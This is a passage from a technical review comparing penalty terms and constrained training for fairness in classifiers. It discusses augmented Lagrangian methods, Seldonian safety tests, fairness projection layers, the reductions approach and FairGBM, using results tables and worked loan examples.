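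Meeting the loss limit does not guarantee fairer decisions. Kliachkin and colleagues found that the switching subgradient method satisfied the constraint best of all the methods, but its independence and separation gaps were larger than those of plain training.

The test figures for the plain augmented Lagrangian may be left over from an earlier experiment. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) reported the same test error and gaps for this method, down to the standard deviations, in the first version of the same paper. They later changed how they split the data, and the results for every other method changed. On the training data, the newer version of the paper gives this method an error of 0.210 and an independence gap of 0.083, close to the smoothed variant's 0.208 and 0.074. The apparently large gain in fairness, from 0.098 to 0.058, is therefore weak evidence for constraints.

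### The penalty sweep

To choose the settings, the researchers trained five models for 30 seconds with each candidate setting and measured the loss and the violation on validation data. The violation is apparently how far the difference in loss exceeds the tolerance, since it is exactly zero for many settings. The penalised models in the table all used the same learning rate.

| Setting | Validation loss | Violation |
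|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| Penalty weight 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Penalty weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Penalty weight 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, lowest loss | 0.424 | 0.011 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, chosen setting | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian, chosen setting | 0.445 | 0.007 |

The loss rises steeply once the weight exceeds 2. At a weight of 4, the network did worse than a model that gives everyone the same well-chosen score, which would have a loss of about 0.57 to 0.62. Nearly all the network's scores were probably close to 0.5, where both groups have the same loss and the same value of any accuracy measure based on scores. Kliachkin and colleagues did find that the penalised model's scores clustered in the middle of the range.

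At moderate weights, the penalty looks better. A weight of 1 halved the violation without raising the loss, which beat nine of the 12 augmented Lagrangian settings on both measures. The other three had lower violations, of about 0.007, with losses of about 0.445. The penalty needed a weight of 3 and a higher learning rate to reach that violation, and its loss was 0.523. The constraint is therefore better when the user needs a violation that low. But the benchmark includes no weights between 2 and 3, a range over which the loss rises from 0.421 to 0.539. The violations also varied between runs by about as much as their averages.

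The tolerance is also very small for a validation set of 1,792 people. Even if the two groups were the same size, the measured difference in loss would have a standard error of about 0.024, assuming again that individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. None of the augmented Lagrangian settings met the limit on these data, but the validation set is too small to show whether they would meet it in the population.

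A model's loss can rise while its decisions stay nearly as accurate. If a person has a high income, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, but both lead to the correct prediction. The penalty weight of 3, chosen to satisfy the constraint, gave a validation loss of 0.539, yet the penalised model's test error was 0.211, against 0.209 for plain training. The strong penalty made the model less confident, which matters much more to a lender who sets interest rates from the scores than to one who only approves or rejects applications.

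### Virginia: marital status in five groups

The Virginia task gives a more direct comparison because the penalty and the constraint target the same quantity. The constraint requires the average loss for each of five marital-status groups to be within 0.05 of the mean of the five averages. The penalty is a weight times the sum of the five absolute differences from that mean, so it penalizes any difference, however small. Without a fairness term, the differences for widowed, divorced and never-married people exceeded the constraint's limit.

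The table gives the validation results, averaged over five runs of 60 seconds each. The violation is the largest among the groups.

| Setting | Validation loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four settings | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |
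| Switching subgradient, chosen setting | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| Stochastic ghost, chosen setting | 0.587 | 0.007 |

A penalty weight of 0.4 gave the lowest loss of any setting with a violation of 0.001 or less. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had a loss at least 0.018 higher, though its violation was about zero. If a violation of 0.001 is too large, the best listed setting is a constrained one, with a loss of 0.530 against 0.550 for the penalty at a weight of 0.5. A penalty weight slightly above 0.4 might well do better than both.

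Kliachkin and colleagues call the penalty's performance comparable to that of the three constrained algorithms. They add that the penalised model met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. They report no error rates or selection rates for Virginia, so the task can't show which method loses less accuracy. It does show that a tuned penalty can match constrained training at meeting the limits, even with a neural network, where the convex theory doesn't guarantee this.

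### Counting the settings

The appendix gives enough detail to count the settings the researchers tried for each method. The last row is the total training time, with five runs per setting.

| | Penalty | Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | Switching subgradient | Stochastic ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma settings | 7 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| Virginia settings | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Total minutes | 37.5 | 50 | 75 | 132.5 |

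The penalty was tried with the fewest settings on Oklahoma and tied for the fewest on Virginia. Its count for each task includes one run with no penalty, and the 12 Oklahoma settings for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian include four for the plain version. The researchers chose how widely to search, so these counts do not measure how many settings a user would need. They were also using the constrained algorithms for the first time, and an experienced user might need fewer attempts.

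Kliachkin and colleagues conclude from the same tables that the constrained methods, above all the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, are less sensitive to their settings than the penalty. The Virginia results support this for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian. Its two step sizes varied by a factor of five, yet all four combinations met the limit with similar losses, so a user could have tried any one of them and stopped. Raising the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the model from a clear violation to none, so a user would have had to search for the right value.

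Some of that sensitivity is expected, though, because the penalty weight determines how fair the model will be. Changing a constraint's tolerance would also change the result. The methods should be compared by the number of runs each needs to reach a stated limit, and on the Virginia data the smoothed augmented Lagrangian needs the fewest.

The results are less favourable on Oklahoma, where the tolerance was a tenth as large. Across the eight settings of the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, the loss stayed between 0.424 and 0.447, but the violation ranged from 0.007 to 0.019. Training with no fairness term gave a violation of 0.020, so the constraint had almost no effect in the worst setting. One setting of the plain version did worse, with an average violation of 0.028 and wide variation between runs.

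The other two algorithms were harder to tune. For the switching subgradient method, halving the step size for the constraint, from 0.05 to 0.025, raised the violation from zero to 0.018 and lowered the loss from 0.626 to 0.469. The ratio of its two step sizes therefore acts much like a penalty weight, and the researchers found no combination on Oklahoma that gave a competitive loss and kept the violation within the limit. They describe the stochastic ghost method as difficult to tune because it has the most hyperparameters. On Oklahoma, 17 of its 19 configurations had a higher loss and a higher violation than training with no fairness term.

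Choosing an algorithm is therefore part of the tuning. A user who had started with the stochastic ghost method would have concluded that constraints need far more work than penalties. Even for the Lagrangian methods, *Constrained Optimization Overview*, the guide to the researchers' humancompatible-train software, says that users "sometimes should" modify the update rules.

### Larger searches in the follow-up

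Bosák and colleagues searched much more widely to test the stochastic penalty-barrier method, a new constrained algorithm. On each fairness task, they tried five settings for ordinary training, 75 for the switching subgradient method, 100 for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian and 360 for their own method, with five runs of each. They acknowledge that their method has more settings to choose, but report that a comparable or higher share of them works well. They don't report losses or violations for penalised models on the fairness tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether a penalty would have needed a smaller search.

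On income data from Florida, with six groups defined by sex and marital status and a tolerance of 0.1, ordinary training had a loss of 0.305 and exceeded the tolerance by 0.210. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian met the tolerance with a loss of 0.351, and the new method came within 0.002 of meeting it, with a loss of 0.350. These are the best results from each search, measured on the training data.

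Even a large search did not always find settings that made a constrained algorithm useful. One task was to sort photographs into 100 classes, with the classes as the groups and a limit on the difference in loss between every pair, which makes 9,900 constraints. Ordinary training, which does not enforce the limits, met all of them and fitted the photographs almost perfectly. The best of the 100 settings for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian also met every limit, but its loss was 4.58, close to the 4.61 that comes from guessing all 100 classes with equal probability. Like the Lehigh model that predicted a low income for almost everyone, it satisfied its constraints by learning almost nothing. The new method reached a loss of 0.001 on the same task.

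The follow-up also timed one pass through the photographs. With all 9,900 constraints, a pass took 1.84 seconds with a penalty, 1.98 seconds (8% longer) with the smoothed augmented Lagrangian and 2.26 seconds (23% longer) with the new method. The times hardly changed with the number of constraints.

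## Enforcing the limit at prediction time: the fairness layer

Penalties and constraints both act on training data, so neither directly controls how a classifier treats new people. A model that meets a limit in training often exceeds it on new data, especially for small groups. Researchers have tried to prevent this by enforcing the limit on separate data, testing the model before release, and adjusting its predictions. The fairness layer takes the last approach, building the adjustment into the network.

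### Sampling error and overfitting

Suppose a lender trains on 2,000 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and approves about 30% of each. The standard error of the selection rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 0.046, for group B and 0.010 for group A. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is therefore 0.047, almost as large as a tolerance of 0.05, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 0.08. The lender would need about 260 applicants from group B to conclude from a measured gap of zero, with 95% confidence, that the true gap is within 0.05. If the measured gap were 0.03, the lender would need about 4,900.

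That calculation assumes that the lender measures the gap on records not used in training. If it uses the training records, overfitting also tends to make the measured gap too small, whereas sampling error can make it too large or too small. To raise group B's selection rate from 0.20 to 0.30 in training, a model must approve ten more of the group's 100 applicants. A flexible model can do this by learning details peculiar to those ten, such as an unusual mix of employer and postcode. Few new applicants share these details, so group B's selection rate among new applicants stays near 0.20.

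### Separate data for the constraint

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) adapts the proxy-Lagrangian method to reduce this overfitting. The method splits the training records in half, learning the model's parameters from one half and adjusting the multipliers according to violations in the other. Learning the quirks of ten people in the first half doesn't narrow the gap in the second, so the multiplier keeps rising until the model changes in a way that also works on the second half.

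When there is only one limit, there is only one multiplier, which leaves little room for overfitting even if the model has millions of parameters. For idealised versions of the method, Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on how much the violation can differ between the second half and the population. The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but it is loose for small groups. With 10,000 records in the second half and a limit on a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the bound is roughly 0.25 at 95% confidence.

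The experiments used a simpler version with no guarantee. The researchers compared it with training that used all the records for both purposes, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives results on test data, with violations in percentage points.

| Data | Error, shared data | Violation, shared data | Error, separate data | Violation, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in communities | 17.3% | 2.2 | 19.9% | −0.8 |
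| Matching business listings | 22.2% | 7.3 | 22.1% | 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 1.1 | 16.9% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 3.8 | 37.8% | 0.4 |

Using separate data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.6 points because the model learned from half as many records. On the business listings, neither version met all 19 limits even on the data used to enforce them, so overfitting was only part of the problem. The researchers deliberately used larger neural networks than necessary on Adult and COMPAS, so overfitting there was worse than a careful user would see. In a simulated task, the benefit of separate data was greatest for the largest network and smallest for a linear model.

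The average violation on COMPAS was 0.4 points, so at least some of the models exceeded the limit. On Adult, 1.3 points of accuracy seems like a lot to give up to remove 0.6 points of violation. Training on all the records with a slightly stricter tolerance might have lost less accuracy, but Cotter and colleagues did not test this.

The method gives constraints a protection that tuned penalties often already have, because anyone who chooses a penalty weight by checking the gap on validation data enforces the limit on separate data. Cotter and colleagues similarly liken their multipliers to settings that users tune on a validation set.

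### A safety test before release

Separate data makes violations smaller but doesn't tell the user how likely one is. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that let the user limit this probability. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user states a tolerance and the highest acceptable chance, δ, that the algorithm will return a model that exceeds it. The algorithm then works as follows:

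1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the tolerance. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Suppose group A's selection rate may exceed group B's by at most 0.05, and δ is 5%. A candidate model approves about 30% of applicants and has a measured gap of 0.03. With 2,000 held-out applicants from each group, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.054 on the gap, which is over the limit, so the lender gets no model. With 5,000 from each group, the bound is 0.045 and the candidate passes.

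Unlike the normal approximation, Hoeffding's inequality holds at any sample size, but it requires about 7,500 applicants from each group to pass the same candidate, compared with about 2,800 for the approximation. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a forerunner of the Science paper, says strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical and recommends approximate versions as a middle ground.

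Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithms on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting from nine entrance exams whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0. They used five definitions of fairness between men and women and ran 250 trials at each sample size. For comparison, they also tested Fairlearn, which implements the reductions approach, and the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. Both produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five with no significant loss of accuracy, as Thomas and colleagues report. With small samples, however, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no model, whereas the other methods always returned one. A later tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit repeats the experiment with 50 trials per sample size. That is enough to check the trends, but an estimated failure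 rate of 5% would have a standard error of three percentage points.

The experiment supports the safety test more than any particular way of training. Methods that leave no margin below the limit were likely to fail on new students anyway. A lender could give a penalised model the same test, since the calculation doesn't depend on how the model was trained. But it could use the held-out data only once. If the lender trained models with 20 penalty weights, all of them slightly too unfair, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. It should choose the weight using the first part of the data and test only the chosen model on the held-out part.

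*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents Seldonian algorithms as an alternative to tuning penalty coefficients, but notes that they can't regulate a model a third party has already trained. A safety test can reject such a model but not repair it.

Thomas and colleagues also compared their approach with a penalty, though not for a classifier. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an ordinary learning algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar still often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. The ordinary algorithm had no safety test, so this result also gives little evidence of how well a tuned penalty would work with one.

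### Projecting a batch of scores

Even a model that passes a safety test can exceed the limit on a particular day's applicants. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, prevent this for certain limits by correcting each batch of outputs. Their fairness layer is the last layer of a neural network. It takes the raw scores for a batch of people, z, and returns the closest scores, p, that meet the limit. For two groups, it solves

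minimise Σ(pᵢ − zᵢ)² subject to |average p in group A − average p in group B| ≤ ε.

This operation is called a projection. In the classification experiments, the scores are logits, the numbers a network produces before converting them to probabilities. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves anyone whose logit is above zero.

In a batch of three applicants from group A and two from group B, the raw averages are 1.0 and −0.5, a gap of 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.5, the layer has to remove the excess of 1.0. The smallest adjustment shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. Each group's share of the shift is proportional to the size of the other group, so members of group A move down by 1.0 × 2/5 = 0.4 and members of group B move up by 1.0 × 3/5 = 0.6.

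| Applicant | Raw score | Decision | Projected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | approve | 1.6 | approve |
| A2 | 0.7 | approve | 0.3 | approve |
| A3 | 0.3 | approve | −0.1 | reject |
| B1 | −0.1 | reject | 0.5 | approve |
| B2 | −0.9 | reject | −0.3 | reject |

The new averages are 0.6 and 0.1, so the gap is exactly 0.5. The projection changes two decisions, and the selection rates become 0.67 and 0.50. With a single limit, the layer has the same effect as giving group A a threshold of 0.4 and group B a threshold of −0.6. With several overlapping groups or bounds on the scores, no simple formula exists, so the layer calls an optimisation solver.

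### Passing gradients through the layer

Training has to work out how a change in each raw score affects the loss after projection. While the limit binds, the projected scores are a linear function of the raw ones, plus a constant, so this calculation is simple. Let a be the vector that turns scores into a gap. For the batch above, a = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2, −1/2). If v is the change in projected scores that would reduce the loss, the layer passes back

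v − (a·v / a·a) a

which is v without the part that would alter the gap.

For example, suppose A1 would repay, and raising A1's score would reduce the loss, so v = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Then a·v is 1/3, a·a is 5/6, and their ratio is 0.4. The layer passes (0.87, −0.13, −0.13, 0.20, 0.20) back to the network. A step in that direction raises both groups' averages by 0.20 and leaves the gap unchanged. When the raw gap is already below the tolerance, the layer changes neither the scores nor the gradients.

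Troxell and colleagues prove that the layer never enlarges a gradient and that the gradient exists almost everywhere. The layer therefore can't destabilise training by making gradients very large, as a heavy penalty can. But training with the layer doesn't push the network to close the gap in its raw scores, because the layer removes the excess before the loss is calculated. A lender who switched the layer off after training could be left with an unfair model.

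### Results on faces

Troxell and colleagues trained five kinds of network on two collections of photographs. The task on CelebA was to detect a smile, with limits applied to race and gender groups. The task on FairFace was to predict whether a person was over 30, with limits applied to combinations of race and gender. They compared the layer with two penalised versions and with projection after training, in which an ordinary network is given the same projection only when making predictions. One penalised version used a large fixed weight, and the other used a weight chosen by validation, which was nearly as large. The accuracy of the two penalised versions differed by at most 0.1 points.

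| Network | CelebA: layer | Projection after training | Penalty | FairFace: layer | Projection after training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.8% | 88.8% | 50.1% | 80.8% | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 50.1% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 50.1% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 50.0% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 55.0% |
| Small network | 81.4% | 80.9% | 50.1% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 55.0% |

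All the methods met the limits. The penalised networks had almost identical accuracies whatever their design, which suggests that they had become trivial classifiers. Constrained training can also produce a trivial classifier, as it did for the Lehigh model with two limits on Adult.

Most of the layer's advantage over the penalty comes from the projection, not from training with the layer. With Swin-T on CelebA, projection after training was 38.7 points more accurate than the penalty, and training with the layer added another 3.0. Across both datasets, the layer's advantage over projection after training ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 points. Projection after training also needs no search over penalty weights, since the user trains one ordinary network and sets the tolerance.

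### Limits that a penalty could hardly meet

The tolerances, in average logits, were extremely strict, at 0.001 for CelebA and 0.0001 for FairFace. Suppose a test set has 1,000 people from each of two groups, and logits have a standard deviation of 2. Even if the groups' averages are equal in the population, their averages in the test set will typically differ by about 0.09 by chance, which is 90 times the CelebA tolerance and 900 times the FairFace tolerance. A model trained with a penalty or a hard constraint could reliably meet such a limit on new people only if its scores hardly varied. The layer can meet it because it uses the new people's own scores to make the correction.

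Choosing the smallest penalty weight that meets the limit therefore almost inevitably selects a collapsed model. The result shows that a penalty is a poor way to equalise averages to four decimal places in every sample, but not how much accuracy a penalty would lose at a tolerance a lender might need. fairness_training's *Training Models*, part of the guide to the researchers' software, suggests starting with a tolerance of 0.05, 500 times looser than the one for FairFace. It also lists too tight a tolerance as a possible cause of solver failures.

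Troxell and colleagues did repeat the experiment with tolerances ten times looser, 0.01 for CelebA and 0.001 for FairFace.

| Network | CelebA: layer | Projection after training | Penalty | FairFace: layer | Projection after training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 89.5% | 87.1% | 64.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.7% | 86.1% | 52.2% | 77.7% | 74.8% | 55.1% |
| DenseNet | 89.8% | 87.4% | 50.1% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 55.1% |
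| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 74.3% | 55.1% |
| Small network | 81.5% | 79.4% | 50.1% | 67.0% | 66.3% | 55.1% |

At the looser tolerances, two of the penalised networks on CelebA recovered part of their accuracy, which is consistent with the strict limits having caused the collapse. These tolerances are still far smaller than the chance difference of 0.09, so the second table does not test ordinary tolerances either.

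The results in the tables also vary for other reasons. Loosening a limit can't lower the best attainable accuracy, yet the Swin-T network with the layer lost 2.3 points on CelebA and 3.4 on FairFace when the limit was loosened. Those drops are about as large as the layer's typical advantage over projection after training, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. Its direction is fairly consistent, since the layer did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons and tied in the other.

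### Collapse on the loan data

In the loan experiment, the task was to predict default from 2,102 applications to the US Small Business Administration. The average logits had to agree to within 0.01 between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. Troxell and colleagues repeated the experiment on 25 random splits of the data. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the model predicted the same class for every business.

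The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen business that defaulted has a higher predicted risk than one that didn't. The collapsed model's AUC was about 45% lower than the layer's. A drop of that size would take an AUC of 0.91 to 0.5, the value for random scores. The layer's AUC was only 1.46% higher than that of projection after training.

A weight of 1,000 doesn't represent a tuned penalty, but Troxell and colleagues say they could not find a better weight. Small increases in the weight often made the model predict default for everyone or for no one, and the violation on validation data poorly predicted the violation on test data. Changing the form of the penalty did not help, so they left the tuned penalty out of the comparison. This is evidence that penalties can be hard to tune on small datasets, although they don't list the weights they tried.

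Noise in small batches inflates the squared gap, as it does with the Lehigh penalty, and could explain much of the collapse. If logits have a standard deviation of 1 and a batch contains 50 businesses from each of two groups with equal true averages, this noise adds about 40 to the loss at a penalty weight of 1,000. Better predictions can't offset that, because a model that gives every business a probability of 0.5 already has a log loss of only 0.69.

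The face penalty sums squared gaps over all pairs of groups, which makes the problem worse. FairFace has 14 groups and the formula counts each pair twice, so the sum has 182 terms. With 18 photographs per group in a batch, noise alone would add about 20 to the loss even at a weight of 1. A fairer test of a squared penalty would subtract the expected contribution of noise, or estimate the two factors of the square from separate samples, as the Prague researchers' augmented Lagrangian does.

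### Wages and artificial data

The wage experiment is a regression task, in which the model predicts a number. The data cover 1,200 employees, and five characteristics, including gender and age, define ten groups. In each group, the average prediction had to match the average actual wage to within 0.0001.

| Method | Limits met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
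| Penalty weight 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Projection after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |

Here a search over powers of ten found a penalty weight that met every limit, but the resulting model's error was about 12% higher than the layer's. The extra error probably arose because the model was hard to train, since these limits need not conflict with accuracy. Ordinary linear regression with an indicator for each characteristic makes the average error zero in each of these groups, so a suitable model could in principle minimise the squared error and the penalty together. The penalty is a sum of absolute values, which is not smooth, and this may have made it hard to minimise with gradient training.

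The layer also used the actual wages to calculate its correction. This is reasonable for a company reviewing the pay of current staff, but impossible for a new employee whose wage is unknown. Equalized odds has the same problem because it depends on who would actually repay.

The errors are another reason for caution, because the models may have learned very little about wages. The layer keeps predictions between 0 and 1, which suggests that Troxell and colleagues rescaled wages to that range. If wages were spread evenly over that range, predicting the average wage for everyone would give an error of 1/12, or about 0.0833.

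Troxell and colleagues also generated 32 artificial regression datasets, each with 40,000 records, and required the groups' average predictions to agree to within 0.05. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of them, depending on the batch sizes. It did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets with tight bounds on the predictions, where projecting after training may avoid poor local minima.

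The tuned penalty broke the limit in 11 cases when batches were large, even though the researchers had chosen its weight on validation data. Sampling error could explain small violations, because the validation sets had only 2,400 records. It can't explain the seven cases where the gap was about seven times the tolerance, or the four where it was more than 15 times. These datasets give better evidence against penalties than the face data does, because the tolerance was more realistic.

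### What the guarantee covers

Like other limits on average scores, the layer's limit doesn't control selection rates. In the worked example, these still differed by 17 percentage points after the projection. Troxell and colleagues accept this because a limit on approvals would make the projection non-convex. If fairness has to hold for yes-or-no decisions, fairness_training's *Core Concepts* advises users to consider alternatives.

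The layer also needs each person's group as an input when it makes a prediction. A penalised model may use group membership only in training, so the layer has information in this comparison that the penalised model lacks. Projecting the scores of a moderately penalised model would make the comparison more even, but Troxell and colleagues did not report this.

One person's result can depend on who else is in the batch. Applicant B1 had a raw score of −0.1, and the layer raised it to 0.5 because group A's average was much higher than group B's. If the lender had processed the same two group B applicants with group A applicants whose scores averaged −0.2, the gap between the group averages would have been 0.3. The layer would then have changed nothing, and the lender would have rejected B1, even if B1's file were identical.

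Meeting the limit in every batch doesn't ensure that it holds overall, either. Suppose one batch contains nine people from group A and one from group B, all with a score of 0.9. Another contains one from group A and nine from group B, all with a score of 0.1. The gap is zero in each batch, but the overall average is 0.82 for group A and 0.18 for group B. To rule this out, fairness_training's *Inference* requires every large batch to contain both groups in the same proportions. A lender may be able to arrange that by collecting applications for a week, but not if it answers each one immediately.

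For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty on the gap in each batch and adjust its multiplier as batches arrive. They prove that the average of the batch gaps, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to the tolerance or below. Their bound on any excess over the tolerance shrinks with the fourth root of the number of batches, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many batches. According to fairness_training, there is no guarantee for any finite number of batches, and the average batch gap can differ from the overall gap.

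Small batches also reduce accuracy substantially. With the ResNet-18 network and a hard projection, accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.9% in batches of 128 to 76.5% in batches of four. On FairFace, it fell from 76.9% in batches of 256 to 59.4% in batches of 14, close to the 55% of a trivial classifier. A batch of 14 has room for only one person from each group, so requiring equal group averages means giving all 14 people almost the same score. Troxell and colleagues say that the adjustable multiplier can improve accuracy in the smallest batches. But if we read their tables by the rule in their algorithm, the multiplier lowered accuracy to 75.1% on CelebA in batches of four and to 57.6% on FairFace in batches of 14.

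## Comparing methods at equal fairness

Comparing the accuracy of these methods properly requires tuning each one and then measuring accuracy at the same level of unfairness. Few experiments do both. In those that come closest, constraints have no consistent accuracy advantage over penalties, and an ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group often does as well as any model trained to be fair.

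### A constraint as a series of weighted problems

The reductions method turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems in which some records count for more than others. Agarwal and colleagues presented it in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, and Fairlearn includes it. According to *BiMi Sheets*, the underlying learner only has to fit a model and make predictions. It needs no information about the constraint or the groups.

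The loan example from the start shows how a round works. The lender has 100 applicants from each group and wants each group's selection rate to be within 0.025 of the overall rate, which for two equal groups means a gap of at most 0.05. This gives four limits, because each group's rate can be too high or too low. Each limit k has a multiplier

λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ))

where θₖ is a running total of that limit's violations, multiplied by a step size, and B caps the sum of the multipliers.

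All the totals start at zero, so the first-round multipliers are equal and cancel out. The learner returns the ordinary classifier, which approves 80% of group A and 48% of group B, or 64% overall. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.16, and the limit is 0.025, so group A's rate is too high by 0.135 and group B's is too low by the same amount. With a step size of 2 and a cap of 1, the multipliers on these two limits rise to 0.262, and the other two fall to 0.138. Dividing the difference of 0.124 by each group's share of the applicants (0.5) gives a penalty of about 0.25 for approving anyone in group A and an equal reward for approving anyone in group B.

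| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Label in round 2 | Weight in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.25 | repays | 0.75 |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.25 | defaults | 1.25 |
| B, repaid | 1 | −0.25 | repays | 1.25 |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.75 | defaults | 0.75 |

Each record's weight is the difference between its two costs, and its label is the prediction with the lower cost. In the second round, the learner trains on these weighted records. If it can use group membership, its ideal classifier approves members of group A whose probability of repaying is above 0.625 and members of group B whose probability is above 0.375. The algorithm then measures the new selection rates, updates the totals and trains again. If the surcharge passed 1, labels would change too. At 1.2, for example, an applicant from group A who repaid would be labeled a defaulter in the next round,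 with a weight of 0.2.

The algorithm stops when neither the classifier nor the multipliers could improve by more than a chosen amount, ν. It returns a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. Checking whether to stop can take a second fit in each round.

The guarantee is weak for any practical number of rounds. The mixture may exceed its limits on the training data by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, so keeping the excess to about 0.02 requires a cap B of about 50. With ν at 0.01, the bound on the number of rounds is then more than 600 million. Real runs are far shorter, but even ten fits cancel much of the saving expected from a constraint. With ten fits, a bisection search for a penalty weight could use two for the endpoints and eight to narrow the interval by a factor of 256.

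Agarwal and colleagues also tested grid search, a simpler version that is very close to tuning a penalty. It trains one classifier at each of a range of fixed multipliers, and the user picks the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups and demographic parity, the search covers only one multiplier. With four groups it covers three, or six for equalized odds, which the researchers considered too many.

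They compared grid search over fixed weights with the full constrained method on census income data, COMPAS, bar exam records and a Dutch census, using logistic regression and boosted trees. On the training data, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest fairness gaps, as the theory of weighted rates would predict. On the test data, its results very closely matched those of the constrained method. So when the grid search is small enough to run, fixed weights lose little or no accuracy.

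### Constraints inside boosting

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. It is among the most accurate methods for tabular data. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) puts the constraint inside this process, so one boosting run replaces the series of fits.

They use the proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues, fitting each new tree with a surrogate for the error rates and setting the multipliers from the true rates. The surrogate only loosely approximates a missed positive, with a value of 0.69 for a person exactly at the threshold and about 5 for someone with a score of 0.007. This looseness matters less here because the multipliers don't depend on the surrogate.

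Boosting suits this method for two further reasons. Its objective is convex in the model's outputs, unlike a neural network's objective, which is not convex in the network's parameters. Each intermediate model is also the first part of the final one, so a random mixture of all of them takes no extra memory. Cruz and colleagues note that the last model alone often performs about as well as the mixture, though without the mixture's guarantee.

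The main experiment used 1.6 million census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The goal was to equalise men's and women's false negative rates, the shares of high earners the model misses. Every method had a budget of 100 trained models. Exponentiated gradient (the full reductions method) and grid search each had ten runs of ten models. Random search treated the fixed multipliers as settings and drew them at random. The table gives test results for models chosen by a score weighted three quarters on accuracy and one quarter on fairness. A fairness of 100% means equal rates, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

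| Method | Fairness | Accuracy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 74.6% ± 3.6 | 81.1% ± 0.9 | 4.6 |
| FairGBM | 99.3% ± 0.9 | 81.7% ± 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 93.8% ± 0.1 | 81.6% ± 0.2 | 99.4 |
| Grid search | 65.8% ± 1.4 | 81.8% ± 0.1 | 43.8 |
| Random search | 41.5% ± 26.5 | 77.5% ± 3.1 | 37.1 |

FairGBM was significantly fairer than every other method. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of ordinary boosting, exponentiated gradient or grid search. It took about twice as long as ordinary boosting and a tenth as long as exponentiated gradient.

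The two searches over fixed multipliers did badly here. Random search was less fair and less accurate than boosting with no fairness term, so most of the multipliers it drew must have been unsuitable. This supports the claim that weights are hard to guess, but it is weak evidence about well-tuned weights, since a search that included a multiplier of zero could always select ordinary boosting. On the other four census tasks, FairGBM was clearly best on one, tied with exponentiated gradient on another, and tied with both exponentiated gradient and grid search on the remaining two.

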